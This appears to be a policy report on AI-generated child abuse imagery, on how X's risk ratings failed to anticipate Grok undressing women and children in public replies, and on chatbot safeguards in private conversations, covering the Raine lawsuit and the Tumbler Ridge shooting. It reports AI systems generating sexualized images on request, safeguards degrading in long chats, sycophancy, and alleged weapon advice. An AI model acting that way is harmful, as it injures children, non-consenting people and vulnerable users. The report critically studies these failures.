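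Reports still matter once an image circulates. In Britain, children can report sexual images of themselves through the Report Remove service. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The figures cover images made with ordinary editing as well as AI, and can only include images that the children found out about.

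Some of the failures are more familiar. In 2025 IWF analysts found AI companion sites that offered explicit conversations with simulated child characters and could generate criminal images alongside the chats. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, members of the public had reached these services by clicking on ads on mainstream social media platforms. The ads, unlike the conversations, were public, so social media firms had a chance to stop them with an ordinary review of advertising.

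### The firm can remove the content before much harm is done

Removing an image can limit the harm caused by its spread, but is too slow to prevent harm that begins as soon as the image exists. In 2025 NCMEC sent firms more than 172,000 notices about abusive or exploitative material, and the images or videos came down an average of 2.6 days later. The IWF warns that offenders can make new abuse imagery within seconds using simple prompts.

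This difference matters in sextortion cases. An offender used to need a sexual image from a child before threatening to publish it. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude image and the offender made one with AI, then used it as blackmail. The harm starts when the child receives the threat, and if the offender never posts the image, a platform has nothing to remove.

Even before generative AI, moderation often came after the first harm. A photograph of child abuse records a crime that has already happened, so removing it can only prevent further harm. With generative AI, making the image can itself be the first harm, and a tool can publish the image without a separate upload, as Grok did on X.

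For these cases a firm needs to act before the model answers. Gao and colleagues mention that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images connected with US political campaigns before the 2024 election, but that count doesn't include the requests that succeeded.

### Human effort limits the volume

A firm can plan its reviewing around the number of harmful posts people can make, but generative AI makes each one easier to produce. The workshop experts described existing offenders producing more, and they also expected people with little skill to start running scams. They mentioned teenagers using "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. More people can become victims too, because a single photo online may be enough to make someone a target. One expert doubted that an ordinary person would get the quick response a platform might give a celebrity.

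Some of the worst material still takes considerable human effort to make. The IWF found that many of the most realistic images were made with powerful hardware and complex methods that can take months to learn. But offenders share models and technical advice, so one person's work can save many others that effort.

New images take away one of the main ways that reviewers save time, which is recognizing repeats. NCMEC's software identifies copies of files that its staff have already labeled, so that they can concentrate on newer ones. Of the 29.4 million images that firms sent NCMEC in 2025, only 13.9 million were distinct, as were 7.3 million of the 26.3 million videos.

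### What the counts of AI-generated CSAM measure

NCMEC and the IWF both publish figures on AI and child sexual abuse, but they count different things. NCMEC mainly receives reports from firms, while IWF analysts examine material that the public reports or the analysts find. The largest number in the table below is more than 180 times the IWF's figure for the same year.

| Source and period | Count | What it covers |
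|---|---:|---|
| NCMEC, 2025, annual report | 1.5 million | Reports with any link to generative AI, including Amazon's 1.1 million about training data |
| NCMEC, 2025, web page | More than 400,000 | Reports with any link to generative AI, about half of which don't show how anyone used it |
| NCMEC, 2025, annual report | More than 182,000 | Reports of offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM |
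| NCMEC, 2023 to 2025 | More than 158,000 | Images and videos that its staff categorized as AI-generated |
| IWF, 2025 | 8,029 | Realistic AI images and videos that were criminal under UK law |

The difference between NCMEC's two totals for 2025 is about the size of Amazon's contribution. Comparisons over time also need care. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (September 2025) records a rise in AI-linked reports from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. That half-year figure is about as large as the smaller of the later full-year totals, so the two can't be counts of the same thing. The smaller total is still a steep rise from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023, although some of the growth may come from firms looking harder.

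The IWF's numbers are smaller, but they come closer to counting confirmed images. Its 2025 total included 3,443 videos, up from 13 a year earlier. The IWF cautions that this number depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that several open-source video models came out in 2025, and that some offenders may have switched from images to video.

The newest figure covers only still images. The IWF assessed 6,310 criminal AI images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). But 2025 was a low year. The IWF's combined total for 2024 and 2025 was 15,036 images and videos, which implies that it found nearly 7,000 still images in 2024. The number then fell by about a third in 2025. If the pace of early 2026 continued, the year's total would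 easily exceed the total for either earlier year.

The IWF's figures may also omit some of the most realistic AI-generated images. Its researchers label content as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim identifies it as AI, or if the creator left information about how they made it, as Euronews' *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (2026) explains. An image without any of these clues could be counted as an ordinary photograph. As generators improve, the IWF could identify a smaller share of the AI images it examines, even while their true number grows.

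### Whether AI will strengthen defenders

The experts' hope that AI would eventually help defenders came out of five six-hour workshops that Kelley and colleagues held, one for each field. Each workshop had eight to ten people, and participants came from 15 countries overall. The researchers then looked for common themes in the transcripts and the cards participants had written. In every field, participants expected attackers to benefit from AI before defenders did. They imagined defenders later using it to find harmful content at scale, help with investigations, answer extremist propaganda and spare moderators some distressing work.

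The hopeful part of this finding has weaker support than the warning because of how the workshops were designed. In the final exercise, the researchers asked participants to write an optimistic story, set two years ahead, in which AI effectively reduced harm in their field. The 28 stories show what specialists consider possible, but the instructions required a good ending. The researchers acknowledged that the design might have influenced what people said, though they thought open discussion and the experts' existing opinions counterbalanced this. Each field also had only one group, so the researchers could not check whether another group of child-safety or scam specialists would have expected the same.

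## What happened after X said its rules covered AI-generated content?

In its third annual risk report under the DSA, dated August 2025, Elon Musk's social network X said that its rules apply to AI-generated content and that it enforces them "irrespective of the source of creation or generation" (X, 2025). It also rated the remaining risk from CSAM on the platform as low. Four months later, users were asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok was posting the results publicly.

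X's rules forbade sexual images of children and non-consensual nudity, including those made with AI. The low rating was a stronger claim because it implied that X's controls were working.

### How X reached a low rating

X assessed 13 risks, and its staff followed the same steps for each:

1. They estimated the inherent risk, which is the risk before counting any safeguards, from its probability and severity. Severity has three parts: scope (how grave the harm is, especially for vulnerable groups), scale (how widely the content reaches EU users) and remediability (whether victims can recover what they lost).
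2. They graded the strength of X's controls.
3. They multiplied the inherent-risk score by the control score to get the residual risk, which is what remains after the controls. A high or critical residual risk is a Tier 1 priority, a medium one is Tier 2 and a low one is Tier 3.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Inherent risk | Controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | Likely | Very high | Critical | Defined | High |
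| Illegal hate speech | Almost certain | High | Critical | Managed | Medium |
| CSAM | Likely to almost certain | High | High | Managed | Low |
| Gender-based violence, including non-consensual nudity | Likely | High | High | Defined | Medium |

"Managed" is a better grade for controls than "defined", and in these four ratings it makes the residual risk one level lower. Defined controls reduce a critical inherent risk to high and a high one to medium, while managed controls reduce them to medium and low.

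X therefore gave CSAM a lower priority than hate speech, although it considered the harm from CSAM impossible to remedy and most harm from hate speech remediable. This ranking depended on two close judgments. X put the probability of CSAM between "likely" and "almost certain". If it had chosen "almost certain", CSAM would have had the same probability and severity as hate speech, and so presumably the same critical inherent risk and medium residual risk.

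The other judgment was about scale. X gave CSAM and terrorist content the same very high scope, and thought the harm from CSAM was even harder to remedy. But it rated the scale of CSAM as only moderate because users reported less of it, which kept its overall severity at high. If X had rated the severity very high, CSAM would again have matched a risk that X called critical.

These comparisons are approximate because X's labels seem to stand for ranges of scores. X gave elections and public health the same labels for probability, severity, inherent risk and controls, but rated the residual risk medium for elections and low for public health.

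The control grades are also weak evidence of how much harmful content X catches. X graded its CSAM controls "managed" because they were well defined, formalized and regularly managed, with repeatable quality checks. A process can meet all these criteria and still miss a new kind of content. X published some results for its handling of illegal-content reports in the EU. Between October 2024 and March 2025, it resolved them in a median of 2.9 hours and received only 1,952 appeals, which it took as a sign of accuracy. But it overturned 363 of the appealed decisions, or almost one in five, and the figures cannot include illegal content that nobody reported.

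### Why a new feature hardly registers

X estimated probability largely from its own enforcement, counting the posts it had removed or restricted and the accounts it had suspended. It estimated scale largely from user reports. X acknowledged that reports are an imperfect measure because users may report some kinds of content more readily than others.

When a firm launches an image generator, neither the firm nor its users have removed or reported any of the generator's images yet. The estimates can rise only after people have made harmful images and someone has noticed them. If X's tools missed most of the images, the enforcement count would stay low, and so would the estimated probability. User reports are a particularly weak guide to CSAM because people who seek it out have no reason to report it.

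X wrote that generative AI tools and deepfakes may increase the risk of CSAM, but that no particular incident had changed the risk over the past year. It described the danger as people creating illegal content that "may then be disseminated on our Platform". Its main controls suited that danger and included hash matching on uploaded media, blocked search terms and, in most cases, immediate and permanent suspension. For non-consensual nudity, X admitted that it had "no proactive enforcement".

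X had some reason to trust these processes. Early in 2024, AI-generated nude images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the platform. According to X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2024), staff worked around the clock to remove the images and suspend accounts, and X temporarily blocked searches for her name. Afterwards X clarified how moderators should apply its rules to deepfakes and improved its tools for recognizing known images. X did adapt, but to a case where staff could look for images of one very famous person. In the 2024 report, X also admitted that it had no proactive enforcement against non-consensual nudity, so it had not closed that gap a year later.

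### From the first requests to the technical block

Musk's AI firm xAI, which develops Grok, had acquired X in March 2025. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website that August. On X, users could reply to someone's photo, tag the @grok account and ask it to "put her in a bikini". The account's reply was public by default, so strangers could see the altered photo without the person in it publishing anything.

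These requests increased throughout December 2025. That month, X opened image generation and editing to all users, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). On December 28, the @grok account posted an "apology" for sexualized images of two young girls. The chatbot wrote the apology, so it was not a statement by the firm's management.

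On January 3, Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the "same consequences" as people who upload it, and X's Safety account posted almost the same warning. X was extending its rule for uploads to requests made to its own AI. That rule is reasonable for users who deliberately ask for illegal images, but it did not change what Grok would produce, and any penalty would come only after Grok had made and posted the image.

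On January 9, X limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok three days later. On January 14, Yaşar (2026) wrote in *Digital Services Act as AI governance* that X had announced measures to stop the @grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. Yaşar added that X had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" but had announced no changes to the chatbot or model outside that account.

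The problem continued elsewhere. AI Forensics found that on January 20 Grok could still generate sexualized images of people. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly.

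### How many images there were

AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and 20,000 images that the @grok account had posted on X between December 25 and January 1. It did not filter them by subject. AI Forensics found that:

- 53 percent of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those people were women.
- 2 percent, or about 400 images, showed people who appeared to be under 18, including some who appeared to be under five. Not all of them were in minimal attire.
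- 6 percent showed public figures, so blocking searches for a name, as X had done for Taylor Swift, would have protected few of the people in these images.

About 95 percent of the posts that mentioned @grok were replies to other people's posts. This supports AI Forensics' conclusion that users were targeting women's photos without the women's consent, but it can't show whether each woman consented. "Minimal attire" is a broad category that includes images that are neither explicit nor illegal, and apparent age is only an estimate. The sample covers one holiday week, so it may not represent Grok's usual output. It shows the share of images of each kind but not the total number.

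Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) extrapolates from a sample of Grok's images. The center, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate, estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images, 23,000 of them of children, in 11 days after X introduced one-click editing. At that rate of 190 a minute, Grok would have made about 33,000 sexualized images in the 2.9 hours that X typically took to resolve a report of illegal content in the EU.

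The center's estimate for children is less certain than its overall total. It amounts to less than 1 percent of the sexualized images, so it must rest on far fewer examples, and a few wrong guesses about age could change it considerably. The true number could be higher or lower, and a sexualized image of a child does not necessarily meet the legal definition of CSAM. Some writers have overstated the estimate, including Vergnolle (2026), who wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images.

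The two groups used different categories, so their results can't be combined, but both found that Grok was routinely making these images. AI Forensics also found that simple, direct requests were enough to produce them.

### Why the share of these images fell

By January 13 and 14, fewer than 10 percent of the @grok images that AI Forensics examined showed people in minimal attire. AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. If so, changing the product prevented most of these images within days, which X's rules for users had not done.

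But X had made several changes close together. Limiting image generation to paying users probably reduced the number of images, but is unlikely by itself to explain the fall in the share showing people in minimal attire. Verified users had made 22 percent of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If they had asked for the same mix of images as everyone else, about half would still have shown people in minimal attire. For the limit to explain the whole fall, the share among verified users would already have had to be below 10 percent in December, compared with about 65 percent among other users. That is possible, but it would be a very large difference.

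X's technical block is a more plausible explanation. AI Forensics took its second measurement at about the time X announced the block, or just before, but X may have switched it on before announcing it. Users may also have lost interest after the holidays, or worried about prosecution after Musk's warning. AI Forensics did not report a measurement between the warning on January 3 and the limit on January 9, so its figures cannot isolate the warning's effect.

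Some users may have moved to Grok's separate website and app. AI Forensics analyzed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Wired had reported that images made on the website and app were far more explicit than those on X. These findings do not show how many people moved, but they show that a fall in explicit images on X did not necessarily mean an equal fall in harm.

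X could settle much of this by publishing its daily counts of requests, refusals and images for both X and the separate Grok services, and by running the same set of requests before and after each change.

### The duty to assess a feature before launch

An annual report that relies on past enforcement will always come too late to assess a new feature before launch. The DSA addresses this by also requiring very large platforms to assess any feature likely to have a critical impact on their systemic risks before they launch it. X's 2025 report acknowledged this duty and said the firm had a process for meeting it.

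For this kind of assessment, a firm has to consider how people might misuse the feature and then try those misuses itself, because there are no removals or reports to examine yet. Plain requests were enough to produce the images, so X's staff could have found the problem by trying such requests beforehand.

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case also covers X's duty to carry out a separate risk assessment and send it to the Commission before launching functions with a critical impact. The Commission is investigating because it says the risks "seem to have materialised", but it has not yet found that X broke the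 law.

Vergnolle examined X's three published annual reports and found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. X may have a partial answer, because the latest report describes its services as of around June 30, 2025, before Spicy Mode and before X opened image editing to everyone. But xAI already owned X by then, and Vergnolle describes Grok as part of the platform's ecosystem. No annual report could have covered the December features in time, which makes the assessment before launch more important.

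X might also argue that Grok is a separate product. The DSA also covers a platform's "related systems", but doesn't define the term. Yaşar thinks that Grok may well qualify, since people can use it from a tab on X and post its images directly, and Musk said that the two firms' futures were "intertwined". If it does qualify, X would have to assess the model that makes the images as well as the posts that contain them. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Neither view binds the Commission. Yaşar also notes that the law's drafters were mainly thinking of content from third parties.

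Grok's standalone website and app are harder to regulate under the DSA. AI Forensics wrote in January that the law did not then cover them, so pressure on X could leave the same capability available there. However, xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which committed it to identifying risks that include CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. Both X and xAI had therefore accepted, at least formally, that they should look for this kind of harm.

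Too few people may have been responsible for deciding what Grok should refuse to make. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million in the last quarter of that year. The team's size does not include X's own moderators, who work around the clock, but they mostly deal with content that already exists rather than with what Grok should refuse.

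### X's defense

xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company. In November 2026 it told reporters that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" whether real or AI-generated, and that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said that it acts against the accounts of people who try to break its safeguards, notifies the police, and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". AsiaOne also reported that the company had brought at least three federal lawsuits against users it accuses of making such images.

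The company is right that these users bear responsibility, and suing them goes further than warning them. X's restrictions in January also seem to have reduced the problem on the platform. The point about changing tactics fairly describes later attempts to get around the restrictions, but it is a weaker defense of what happened in December, when users could get the images just by asking for them.

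### Where the cases stand

The Commission's case was still open on December 3, 2026. It is separate from the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X for breaking the EU's transparency rules. Musk is trying to overturn that fine.

A case against Meta shows what could come next. On the same day in December, the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated imitations of public figures. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not properly assessed the severity and probability of the risk. Meta had identified the risk, but its first four annual reports described the risk as largely unchanged. Meta can now respond, and if the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the firm up to 6 percent of its worldwide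 annual turnover. The Commission is therefore willing to challenge the ratings in a risk report, including severity and probability, which X used to calculate inherent risk. But the process is slow, as the Commission opened the proceedings against Meta in April 2024, more than two and a half years before it announced this view.

In Britain, Ofcom opened its investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on January 12. It is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). Ofcom called X's January measures a "welcome development" but continued the case (CMS, *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*).

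In October, Ofcom moved to the stage of deciding whether X had met its legal duties. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. X changed its systems to fix this, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites a Reuters finding that Grok had kept making sexualized images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented. Ofcom has not yet ruled on X's handling of illegal content. Figueiredo's *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (2026) reports that X's promises to Ofcom in May about hate and terrorist content are a separate matter.

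In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, and Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and SpaceXSI on November 23. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards. It also alleges that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. Both complaints rely heavily on news reports, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

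The two states are suing under consumer protection law, which makes the firms' public statements part of the case. Virginia argues that the companies misled consumers by saying they had implemented and enforced safeguards against harmful sexualized images. It also says that X's January statements about the new restrictions were false or misleading because people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation. If it wins, a firm that says its safeguards cover an AI product could be liable for that statement, as well as for any failure of the safeguards.

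## What happened when the harm arose in private conversations with chatbots?

Grok posted its images on X, where strangers could report them and researchers could count them. Most chatbot conversations are private, so people outside the firm usually learn what a chatbot wrote only when a relative, a court or a journalist obtains the record.

A harmful reply comes from the firm's own model, so suspending the user may not help. Because a private conversation has no bystanders, any report has to come from the user, who may not want to make one. The user may be a lonely teenager who values the chatbot's company, or someone planning an attack.

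Harm can also build up slowly. Suppose a user mentions over three weeks that they are sleeping badly, have stopped seeing friends and have given away a favorite guitar, and then asks for help with a letter to their family. None of these messages breaks a rule, and a filter that scores each one separately would pass them all. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) likewise notes that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress.

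### Meta's rules for its chatbots

A firm whose model talks to people needs rules for the model as well as for its users. Meta had written such rules in an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters revealed in August 2025. The document covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Its more than 200 pages described behavior that Meta would allow, which was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", as Gizmodo reported. The behavior listed as acceptable included engaging a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations.

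Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the internal AI rules, according to the Reuters story carried by Global News. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, according to *Meta's internal AI rules let chatbots use romantic language with minors* (2025), a digest of the reporting.

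Meta's reply implies that a sound policy existed all along. But this document set the standards for the chatbots, so a better policy elsewhere could protect children only if staff followed it instead of the document's examples. The approvals are also a problem for Meta, because several departments reviewed the document, a familiar safety process, and passed a rule that Meta disowned once a journalist asked about it. The reviewers may have overlooked one passage in a very long document, or they may have read it and thought it acceptable. In his letter to the company, US Senator Markey called the passage's inclusion "inexplicable" and urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether.

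The document is evidence of what Meta permitted, not of how often a chatbot had such a conversation with a child. Meta corrected the written rule by deleting the passages, but only testing could show whether the chatbots then behaved differently. A year later, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every US state. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, links the settlement to a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. The claims in that case were mainly about the platforms rather than the chatbots.

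### How ChatGPT's safeguards fared in long conversations

OpenAI's rules forbade ChatGPT to help with self-harm, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the company's tools for enforcing them. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and to respond with sympathy. ChatGPT referred people who expressed suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Classifiers checked its replies and blocked those that went against its safety training, with stricter settings for minors. During very long sessions, ChatGPT suggested taking a break.

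All but the last of these closely resemble the tools that social media firms use on posts. They suit a single exchange in which someone asks a dangerous question and gets a refusal and a phone number. OpenAI admitted in the same post, on August 26, 2025, that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first, then give a harmful answer many messages later. This is probably because a model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a long history can lead it to depart from what it learned in training. OpenAI also said its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block it.

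On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI. Adam had died by suicide in April after using ChatGPT for about seven months. Edelson's *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The complaint says that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and that ChatGPT had stored his age. It alleges that the software never ended a conversation about self-harm, although ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text and for a picture of a public figure.

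If these figures are right, they show the weakness of judging messages one at a time. A firm that acted only on scores above 90 percent would have had 23 messages to consider in seven months, whereas counting flags per week would have shown a roughly eightfold rise. The classifier could also miss a message when its meaning depended on earlier ones. The complaint says that a photograph Adam sent on his last day got a self-harm score of zero, although the conversation around it made it alarming.

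OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI says that Adam told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The complaint and OpenAI's reply are the parties' arguments, not court findings.

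Both sides' numbers could be correct. If so, OpenAI's referral and flagging tools each worked many times, and the conversations continued anyway. Giving someone a crisis-line number is a sensible first response. Having to give it a hundred times is a sign that the person needs a different kind of help, but a tool that treats every message as the first cannot detect the repetition.

The parties also disagree about when OpenAI moved away from flat refusals. The complaint says that ChatGPT used to decline to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to let users feel heard and never to quit the conversation. OpenAI dates its sympathetic approach to early 2023. A person in crisis may feel abandoned if the chatbot refuses to talk, which is a good argument for sympathy. But a supportive conversation depends on the model getting every reply right, while a flat refusal is easy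 to repeat even at the five-hundredth message. The complaint adds that OpenAI told the model to "assume best intentions", much like the instruction to Grok that Virginia cites in its lawsuit. It also blames the flattering manner of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, a fault that OpenAI admitted when it withdrew an update to the model in 2025.

The complaint's counts of suicide mentions, 213 by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, are weaker evidence than its comparison of two test results, because a reply urging Adam to call a crisis line would also count as a mention. On tests that asked a single harmful question, GPT-4o scored 100 percent for handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it with conversations of several turns, it scored 73.5 percent. The later tests may also have contained harder questions, so length may not explain the whole difference. Still, a firm that quoted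 only the first score would have accurately reported a test that left out the conditions in which its safeguards were weakest.

### What OpenAI changed and how it measured the results

A week after the August post, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It also promised parental controls within a month. That October, OpenAI reported results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work. OpenAI published more in May 2026.

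| Date | What OpenAI tested | Result it reported |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide | 91% of replies met its standard, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 |
| October 2025 | Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
| October 2025 | Long conversations chosen because the model was likely to fail | More than 95% reliability |
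| May 2026 | Long single conversations in which the danger became clear over time | Safe responses improved by 50% for self-harm and suicide, and by 16% for harm to others |
| May 2026 | Danger spread over several conversations | Safe responses improved by 39% for self-harm and suicide, and by 52% for harm to others |

These are real improvements on the problem OpenAI had admitted, but they are hard to combine. The May results have no baseline. An improvement of 50 percent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90, but not a rise from 95, so the May tests must have been harder than the October test of long conversations or different in some other way. OpenAI warned that its future measurements might not be comparable with past ones.

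OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so a score of 91 percent doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails in 9 percent of ordinary ones. What counts as a failure is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Because all the figures describe ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI would need to follow what happened to users afterwards to learn how much harm the changes prevented.

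The May update included a new kind of record, which OpenAI calls a safety summary. A specially trained model writes a short factual note when a conversation contains serious warning signs. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT can use it if a related danger comes up in a later chat. The nearest equivalent in social media moderation is an account's record of strikes for breaking rules, but these notes can record warning signs even when no rule was broken. In OpenAI's tests, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT too cautious with a harmless request or not cautious enough with a dangerous one.

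OpenAI has also tried to test for gradual harm before it reaches users. In a 2026 update on its mental-health work, the company described new evaluations that simulate extended conversations with people in distress.

### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

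The best account of what OpenAI knew comes from O'Leary (2026), a letter to Canada's AI minister from the firm's vice president of global policy. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who decided that the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy, so the firm closed the account. The reviewers then considered whether to tell the police, and did not find "credible and imminent planning". 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* quotes OpenAI's description of the misuse as "furtherance of violent activities". The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

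OpenAI's staff may have disagreed about the decision. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites a Wall Street Journal report that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Edelson is the law firm suing OpenAI on behalf of the Raines, so it has an interest in presenting the most damaging version. OpenAI has confirmed part of the story, telling CP24 (2026) that staff considered a referral and concluded that the interactions did not warrant one.

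OpenAI's software found the account and its reviewers acted on it, so the deciding factor was the escalation threshold, the level of danger at which a firm passes a case to senior staff or the police. OpenAI required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. That standard fits a public threat that names a school and a date better than it fits a private conversation, where someone may return to violence repeatedly without mentioning a place or time.

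OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible because, O'Leary wrote, a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack that could still be imminent. Mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

OpenAI began consulting experts on the change "several months" before the letter, and so before the attack, but O'Leary does not say when the new criteria took effect. If they were in force before February, OpenAI might have caught the case by applying them to accounts it had already closed. A firm that lowers its threshold usually applies the new one only to new cases and does not recheck people it cleared under the old one.

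The ban did little to reduce the danger. Suspending an account works well when the harm is in the posts themselves, but it does not stop someone who plans to hurt people elsewhere, and the firm can no longer see what that person is writing. The attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public, even though it had a system for spotting banned users who return. OpenAI promised Canada that it would improve that system, periodically review its automated thresholds and set up direct contacts with the police.

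A Mother Jones investigation published in November alleges that ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the shooting (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If that is accurate, ChatGPT's refusals failed as well, and a better rule on police referrals would have dealt with only part of the problem. The lawsuit that British Columbia announced in September, and is bringing in California, is about the referral. The province's attorney general accuses OpenAI of failing to notify police of threats made on its platform (Rossland Telegraph, 2026, *Attorney General's statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*).

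### The privacy argument against more referrals

OpenAI objects to reporting every user who seems worrying, on the grounds that people tell a chatbot things they would not post or even tell a friend. In August 2025 it said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect people's privacy "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". It said it might refer threats against other people, after human review.

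OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. If OpenAI reported all of them to the police, officers could not visit everyone, and some of the people they did visit would be frightened or left worse off. Other users would learn to hide such thoughts from the chatbot and would then miss its advice to seek help.

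False alarms make wider reporting harder to justify. People planning an attack are presumably much rarer than people thinking about suicide, and so rare that most of the people an automated system flagged would be harmless, such as novelists, people angry at an employer and students asking about the news.

This is a strong argument against letting software call the police. It is a weaker defense of the Tumbler Ridge decision, because by then reviewers had already picked out the account and were discussing a referral. The harm to privacy from a lower threshold at that stage depends on how many accounts reach it each year and how many of those users turn out to be dangerous. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police, and these figures would let outsiders weigh that harm against the danger.

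Firms also have options between doing nothing and contacting the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom the firm may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a concern. Parental controls can also send parents safety notifications about their teenagers. These options respect privacy better because the user or a parent has agreed to them in advance. For the same reason, they are unlikely to help with someone planning violence who wants nobody to know.

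### Companion apps

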